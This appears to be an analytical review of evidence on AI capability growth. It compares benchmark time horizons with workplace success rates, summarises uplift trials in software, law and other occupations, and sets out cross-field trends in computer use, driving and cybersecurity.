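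For the benchmark side, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. He converted each company's ECI scores into METR time horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as the one he took from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

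*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI R&D with people still involved, but is not significantly speeding up the process from end to end.

Naam doesn't accuse the forecasters of carelessness. He writes that they had no field data and that a benchmark that needs mechanical grading will always favour clear-cut tasks. His critics have raised several objections, some of which would shrink the gap considerably if correct.

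One problem is that ECI scores may not convert reliably to METR's horizons, because the conversion assumes that a model's general benchmark score predicts how long a software task it can handle. But the conversion probably isn't why the gap is so large, since there is also a large gap without it. On METR's own tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes, though METR's 80% horizons are themselves doubtful and OpenAI's researchers used more than one model.

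Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best AI can do. This could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's internal results with the best model from any company. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam based their benchmark estimates on the company's own models. Anthropic would be an exception only if its models' performance dropped less between benchmark and workplace, and there is little public evidence on that. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration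 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam considers this secrecy irresponsible.

The choice of tasks is harder to deal with. Researchers decide what to delegate, and their choices can bias the success rate either way. The rate overstates what agents could do with research work in general if researchers hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, but it understates what agents could do with ordinary problems if researchers also try hard ones because an attempt takes little effort. The mix of tasks also changes over time. OpenAI found that monitoring and technical help had grown noticeably since January, when most agent use went on research and infrastructure code. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind grew from 20% to 40% of all tasks, overall success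 would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. A shift to harder tasks would lower the rate and hide real improvement. OpenAI warned that its comparison between March and October doesn't isolate changes in ability.

A difference in units could also explain much of the gap. METR's hours measure how long a task takes a skilled contractor who is new to the code. In the original paper, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own software. OpenAI's bands use estimates of human effort. If those estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems well, a task in the three-hour band might take one of METR's contractors 15 hours or more, and the two horizons would then be much closer than they look.

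### A constant gap or a widening one

If all these objections failed and the gap really were 33-fold, it would equal about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon at work 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years after at the long-run pace of seven months. That delay would matter a great deal to anyone planning around a date, but progress would still be exponential. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to a forecast based on benchmarks will not correct it.

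OpenAI's two bands give two success rates, just enough to fit METR's two-parameter curve as a rough check. The upper half of the next table shows separate fits for March and October, with the bands placed at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The lower half shows the fits to the remaining tasks if one delegated task in five was impossible for any agent working alone, for example because it depended on information that only a colleague had.

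| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, all tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, if one task in five was impossible | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 3.9 months |
| 80%, if one task in five was impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 80% horizon for all tasks barely changes, which agrees with Naam, and it is close to his figure of 12 minutes. The 50% horizon from the same data doubles every five months, somewhat slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run seven months. So whether progress inside OpenAI looks slow depends largely on which success rate a forecaster picks.

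Impossible tasks could account for much of the difference. If a fifth of the tasks can't be done alone, any agent that is less than perfect on the rest will score below 80% overall at every task length, however much it improves. METR designs its tasks to have no such ceiling. With the ceiling removed, as in the lower half of the table, the 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's. A fixed share of impossible tasks can therefore make a difference in level look like a difference in growth rate.

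Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, and one in five is only an illustration. Even at one in five, the 50% horizon is about four hours at work, against about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The table is also fragile, because its figures come from a curve drawn through two rounded estimates at each date. The 80% rows are the weakest, since they extend the curve down to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. Although the evidence is thin, a large gap in horizon length is well supported. The gap may also be widening, but the data don't establish that.

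For some purposes, the slow growth at 80% matters more than its cause. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs agents that succeed nearly every time on the tasks people assign, including badly specified ones. If an agent quietly gets an impossible task wrong, that is still a failure for the company. Forecasters of unsupervised automation should therefore give Naam's figures considerable weight. Those who expect people to clarify instructions and discard bad attempts have more reason to use the 50% horizon or the success rate with human help.

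OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by keeping a fixed sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and giving the same tasks to each new model. Changes in what people delegate would then not affect the comparison. A few of its researchers could also attempt part of the sample under the same conditions, which would show how many tasks were possible and how long they really take.

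## How much do AI tools speed people up, in software and in other occupations?

OpenAI's success rates describe work that agents finish alone, but most people who use AI at work stay involved. They write the request, wait for the answer, check it and fix it. Uplift is the change in a person's or organisation's speed or output caused by using AI, and an uplift study measures the combined result of these steps. Researchers usually choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, then compare how long the work took, how much people produced or how good it was. A benchmark tests the model without a person, so its score leaves out the time people waste on bad answers and the mistakes they catch.

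Some studies report time saved and others report extra output, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Someone who saves a fraction *r* of her time on each task can do *r*/(1 − *r*) more tasks in the same hours. A 20% time saving therefore allows 25% more output, and a 56% saving allows 127% more.

### The slowdown of early 2025

The best-known trial in software is now dated because it tested models from the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, followed 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The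 developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the result by leading them to split the same work into more tasks. When AI was allowed, they could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists whom METR consulted were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. The developers estimated task times reasonably well, with forecasts for individual tasks that correlated with the real times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

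Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

METR considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, unreliable output, large and complex codebases, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and the developers' familiarity with the projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. With so few developers, METR could not test these explanations separately, but most of them concern experts working in their own codebases. Becker and colleagues noted that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

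Earlier experiments with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, had found much larger gains. In one from 2023, freelancers using Copilot wrote a simple web server in 56% less time, but the task was small, self-contained and of a kind common in the models' training data. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined field experiments at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

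### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that the new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR believes that both estimates probably understate the true effect.

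The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without it.

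Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI would reduce her total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and supports this account. It estimates a speedup of 6% for the whole sample but 12% for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. So the developers could partly tell in advance where AI would help, and AI would probably have sped up the tasks they held back more than the ones they submitted. Even so, 12% is well below the speedup many developers report for themselves.

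METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers also now run several agents at once while working on something else, so it is unclear how many hours a task took. METR is considering running short, intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but would bring back the artificial exercises that the first trial was designed to avoid. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to join.

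### Field data from 2026

Researchers can avoid the refusals by studying people who choose to use AI, but the comparison is less reliable. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft's engineers after the company introduced two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. They estimated how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the record of engineers who never used them.

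The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up start date in October 2025, they found roughly no effect, as expected. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is only the extra gain from agents.

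Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This figure is less trustworthy, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks suit agents. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected several stages of software production, from writing code to releasing it. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete made about 40% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. The increase was 140% once they also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work unattended. With all three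 kinds of tool, they wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. New apps also appeared faster in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, so at 0.25 extra code helps little without extra human work. Some of the added code may also be worth little. Kwa (2026) points out that AI may use more lines for the same function, and that people now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

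The choice of measure can therefore change the answer from 17-fold to 1.3-fold for the same people and tools. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the field in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple figure for all circumstances.

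Few of these measures capture what happens when somebody later has to change the code. In an experiment by Borg (2025) with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, developers who had to extend someone else's code without AI did about equally well whether or not the original developer had used AI. The effect on the person who uses AI may be worse. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. Those with the agent were more accurate on the first task, but they understood the code less well and were no better at extending it. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial, which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises, randomly gave AI to some of 52 developers during a learning task. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test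 without it.

### Law, consulting and customer support

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports one of several recent trials in law. About 100 law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. Those who used AI for the summary finished sooner and produced work that was 50% to 70% better. They also did better at applying the sources, which everyone did without AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shen and Tamkin's result, because having a better summary to work from, rather than having learned more, could explain their advantage. Everyone used AI to revise the memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

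A 2025 trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave law students six tasks and either OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources) or no AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. Both tools also improved quality. The researchers considered theirs the first study to show this consistently across realistic legal work, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). But o1-preview led students to include some invented facts, while those using Vincent made about as many such errors as students without AI. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Neither trial tested practising lawyers in their own cases.

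The most useful recent experiment on consulting and management is Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which compared 13 models by having more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each do professional tasks with one of them. Each year of model progress cut the time they took by 8%, which would add up to about 22% after three years. The gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps. Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, was an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, who worked 12.3% faster and earned better grades when they used models trained with ten times as much computing power.

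By contrast, time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year on METR's long-run trend. The two rates measure different things, and a forecaster who assumed that people's output doubles whenever the time horizon does would badly overestimate output.

The remaining well-known studies used models that are now several generations old. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment on 758 knowledge workers, designed with the Boston Consulting Group. According to EDRM's *Report on the First Scientific Experiment* (2024), GPT-4 improved the quality of their work by 40% on tasks that suited it. On tasks beyond its ability, workers who used it were 19% less likely to give a correct answer.

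In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of 5,172 customer-support agents by about 15%. The gain was 34% for novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The assistant seems to have passed on methods that the best agents already used, which would explain why novices gained most. Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing also found large time savings, mainly for less skilled writers, according to the same summary.

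The table puts the two groups side by side, with the older studies marked.

| Occupation and study | Sample | AI tested | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Software: Demirer and colleagues | 100,000+ GitHub developers | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–2026 | Commits; releases | 180% more; 30% more |
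| Software: METR | 57 open-source developers | Tools of late 2025 | Time per task | 18% less (returning); 4% less (new) |
| Software: Becker and colleagues (older) | 16 open-source developers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% more |
| Software: *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (older) | 4,867 company developers | Code completion | Completed tasks | 26% more |
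| Law: Minnesota Law | About 100 law students | AI tools for summarising sources | Quality of summary | 50–70% better |
| Law: *AI-Powered Lawyering* | Law students | o1-preview; Vincent AI | Productivity on five of six tasks | 34–140% more; 38–115% more |
| Consulting, data analysis, management: Merali | 500+ professionals | 13 models | Time per task | 8% less per year of model progress |
| Translation: Merali (older) | 300 translators | 13 models | Speed | 12.3% faster per tenfold computing power |
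| Consulting: *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (older) | 758 knowledge workers | GPT-4 | Quality on suitable tasks; correctness on unsuitable ones | 40% better; 19% less often correct |
| Customer support: Brynjolfsson and colleagues (older) | 5,172 agents | GPT-based assistant | Productivity | About 15% more |

### Does uplift in coding predict uplift elsewhere?

The results for software range from a 19% slowdown to time savings of more than half, a range about as wide as that for all other occupations combined. The International Center for Law & Economics' review, *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), gives time savings of 15% to more than 50% across six fields, including software, law and translation. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined early studies and found an average gain of 17%, with large differences between studies.

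Within a single occupation, the effect of AI can depend heavily on the worker, the task or the model. Novices in customer support gained more than twice the average. In the consulting experiment, the same model made people better at some tasks and worse at others. Older models only made law students faster, while newer ones also improved the quality of their work. AI initially slowed METR's ten returning developers, but about a year later it probably sped them up. Results can also differ between similar products at the same company. Microsoft's engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, although different people had chosen each tool.

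Occupation may still matter. The studies differ in model, task and outcome, so nobody can tell from the table how much of any difference comes from occupation. To find out, researchers would have to give programmers and, say, accountants the same model in the same month, on tasks equally long and equally familiar to them.

The kind of task may predict how much AI speeds people up better than the occupation does. The freelancers who built a web server in 56% less time could have built 127% more servers in the same hours, a gain within the range for law students with o1-preview. Both groups did self-contained exercises and had little relevant knowledge that the model lacked. METR's developers were slowest in projects they had known for years. To predict how much AI will help a tax adviser with a long-standing client, a forecaster would probably learn more from METR's trial than from the one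 with law students, even though tax advice looks more like law than software development.

Experience also affects the gains, but not in a consistent direction. Less skilled workers gained most in translation, writing and customer support, while at Microsoft both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an overview by aleximas, also finds notable exceptions to the rule that beginners benefit most.

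Coding studies are therefore a poor guide to how much AI tools help people in another occupation. They are a better guide to whether that help is growing, since newer models have helped people more in software, law and consulting.

### Why people misjudge their own uplift

Trials are slow and expensive, so companies often ask their employees how much AI helps. METR's developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even right after finishing the work. People almost never do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Some of the developers also found working with AI less tiring, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time.

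People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the freelancers in the web-server experiment estimated a gain of about 35%, but the researchers measured 56%. A forecaster therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

Another problem is that AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

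Suppose a researcher who works 40 hours a week spends two of them using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 78 hours, so she can truthfully report being almost twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than one hour of her usual work, she has produced slightly less value than in a normal week.

Answers about value are not reliable either. METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

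Logs of AI use avoid some of these errors, but they are still affected by changes in which tasks people do. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven technical staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code. It treats these factors as a loose upper limit on real uplift because they cover only the tasks people chose to do with the agent.

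Surveys can also mislead when they are used to reassure. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

### From uplift to automation

A model that gives people only a small uplift may still be close to doing the work alone. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to write a report without AI. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on the request and 25 minutes checking the result. Half the time the result is useless and she has to write the report herself, which adds 30 minutes on average. The total is 5 + 25 + 30 = 60 minutes, so a trial would find no uplift, even though the model writes half of her reports.

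If a later model succeeds nine times in ten, her average falls to 36 minutes. If she also learns to check its reports in 5 minutes, the average falls to 16 minutes, and she works almost four times as fast. The uplift can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, even if the model improves steadily. Something like this may have happened to METR's developers, since the agents of early 2025 already wrote code that often worked but still needed repair.

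A large uplift doesn't show that the person is unnecessary either. A lawyer who works three times as fast with AI may still decide which questions to ask and which answers to reject. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the wrong task, and the students whose strong drafts got worse, show that these decisions affect the result. If these decisions take up most of the remaining time, further improvements in drafting will save little more of it.

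Most uplift trials compare people with AI to people without it and never test the AI alone, so they can't separate the person's contribution from the AI's. Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, has registered a trial in which the models that participants use will also attempt every task on their own. If the models alone score as well as people who use them, the people are adding nothing to the score on those tasks, however large the uplift. The researchers will also test whether AI helps less when a developer has to work out the requirements from an interview transcript.

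## Are other fields improving at the same rate as coding?

Uplift studies can't show how fast the models themselves are improving. To compare rates, researchers have to test models on their own at several dates, and they have done this for only a few fields. In most of these, AI has improved about as fast as in coding, sometimes from a much lower level. In driving, it has improved several times more slowly.

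### METR's study of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons for mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and driving, and compared them with those for software. It relied almost entirely on existing results from nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long people take to do the tasks.

METR fitted the same S-shaped curve as for its own tasks, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where a benchmark reported separate scores for easier and harder tasks, METR could estimate both a model's horizon and β, the steepness of the curve. Many benchmarks report only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. In those cases METR assumed β was 0.6, the average for its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the reported score. When it tried this shortcut on its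 own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

METR also adjusted for tasks that people often fail. People complete about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of short jobs in ordinary desktop programs, so METR divided the human times for that benchmark by 0.72. This gives the expected total time if people try a task one after another until somebody succeeds.

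Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competitive programming, maths contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

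The driving figure is the only one that comes from real use, and METR had to calculate it differently. METR took the average distance between driver takeovers reported to a tracking website and converted this to time, assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied by 0.69 to estimate how long a drive the software could complete without a failure half the time, assuming failures occur at a constant rate. Drivers may use the software mainly on roads they know it can handle. Tesla is also probably well behind Waymo, which doesn't publish the data METR needed, so the 20-month figure describes Tesla's software better than self-driving in general.

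### Long videos and guessed times

The method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Questions about videos don't meet this condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability.

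The length of a video is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about it, partly because the person can skip to the relevant scene. METR therefore ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by about one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A longer programming job has more steps that can go wrong, but finding the colour of a car in a video is a single step however long the video is.

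METR left out benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the time a task takes humans multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The link between human time and failure can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models did almost as well on questions that take humans a long time as on quick ones, so METR could no longer measure those models' time horizons reliably.

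Some of the human times were close to guesses. For competitive programming, Kwa used the approximate times practice problems had taken him while he was preparing for job interviews. For one set of maths problems, he timed himself on 28 questions. For a well-known maths contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The computer-use horizons are also uncertain, because OSWorld published only overall scores and METR had to assume the slope. METR warned that the trends in this study were fairly sensitive to the assumed times.

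METR also thought it plausible that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, which would make progress look more uniform and faster than it is. The nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Turning a gap into months

The delay for a level gap is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gap. With a 50-fold gap and a doubling time of four months:

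lag = 4 × log₂ 50 = 4 × 5.64 ≈ 23 months

METR's "about two years" for computer use comes from this calculation. A 40-fold gap gives 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27, so the exact ratio doesn't matter much. The doubling time matters more, because at seven months per doubling, the same 50-fold gap would take more than three years to close.

Driving is improving more slowly than coding, so it falls further behind over time. Suppose coding performance doubles every four months and driving performance every 20. In 20 months, coding improves 32-fold and driving twofold. An eightfold improvement takes one year in coding and five in driving, a lag of four years. A 64-fold improvement takes two years in coding and ten in driving, a lag of eight. A forecaster who assumed the lag would stay at four years would predict driving's 64-fold improvement four years too early.

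### Has computer use kept its distance?

METR's figures imply that computer use in early 2027 would be about where software was in early 2025. The 2026 scores are recent enough for a rough check.

People take a median of about 112 seconds to complete an OSWorld task, according to *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses OSWorld for comparison. In May 2025 the best system completed 42.5% of the tasks, and Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. Models reached that level in 2026. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from the companies' own documents, lists three Claude models at about 85% in June, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. By then, XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, had changed it by fixing more than 300 problems and had renamed it OSWorld-Verified.

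XLANG Lab and its collaborators also published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the requirements while it works. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified but 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and Epoch AI puts the average at about 27 per task. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%.

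The new tasks are almost 50 times as long, and METR's curve predicts a large fall in scores for that reason alone, so the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier progress was an illusion. The next table converts the scores into rough horizons, assuming that every task took the median time and that METR's usual slope of 0.6 applies. The human times for the older test include METR's adjustment for failed attempts.

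| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OSWorld | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 2 minutes |
| June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 17 minutes |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

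Opus 4.8 has almost the same horizon on both tests. Between May 2025 and August 2026, the horizon on the older test doubled about every four months, as one would have predicted from METR's study.

The last row is less certain. The score comes from AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), and Steel, which keeps another leaderboard, notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for this run. The best result on Steel's leaderboard is 32.0%, which would imply a horizon of about 40 minutes. METR's chart put software at 59 minutes in March 2025, so on these figures computer use was about a year and a half behind, somewhat less than the lag METR estimated. By November 2026, METR's estimate for software had reached about 40 hours, still 40 to 60 times as long as the horizon for computer use. So computer use has neither caught up nor fallen much further behind.

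Computer-use scores have risen quickly, but a time horizon describes computer use less well than it describes software. Opus 4.7's score implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, so it should have completed nearly 40% of half-hour tasks, but it completed at most 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly, because reaction speed and visual checking matter as well as task length. For example, a person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, while an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

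### Cybersecurity

Security researchers have produced the most direct comparisons since METR's study. Peters (2025) applied METR's approach to five benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity and found that the time horizon doubled about every five months, though the best models in June 2025 had a horizon of only six minutes. A later study by Lyptus Research, which used ten professional security experts, found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It had reached about three hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

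The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the horizon at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

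The three studies roughly agree on the recent growth rate but not on the level. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours by early 2026 would take almost five doublings, or one about every seven weeks. That is much faster than either study's trend, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the test conditions. For example, Peters gave each model a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). For the same reason, it is uncertain how far apart the levels of two fields are unless one group measured both in the same way.

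Cybersecurity is close to programming, so a similar trend there is weak evidence about more distant fields. AISI's tasks involve self-contained systems, and its simulated company networks have no active defenders, so the results have the same measurement gap as the coding benchmarks.

### Professional and freelance work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers much more of the economy. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The results are often open-ended, so no program can fully check them. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place on it when the model came out. On the second edition of that test, Vellum, a company that sells AI software, lists 1,723 points for Fable 5 and 1,853 for its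 successor, Fable 5.1. AI is clearly getting better at professional work, but these points have no fixed relation to human hours, so nobody can tell whether a gain of 130 points is more or less than one doubling of the software horizon.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to put GDPval and several technical benchmarks on one scale. They used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from which models solve it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take (R² = 0.81). They then used this relationship to infer human times for tasks that nobody had timed, and found that the horizon across all the benchmarks doubled about every six months.

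This supports the software trend, but it can't show whether other occupations lag behind. Suppose AI finds a one-hour legal task as difficult as a four-hour programming task. The method would label the legal task as four hours long, which would hide AI's lower level in law. Liu and colleagues checked their inferred times against real ones only for software and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, 92% of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the real ones. An equally good match for law or nursing would be much stronger evidence of a common scale.

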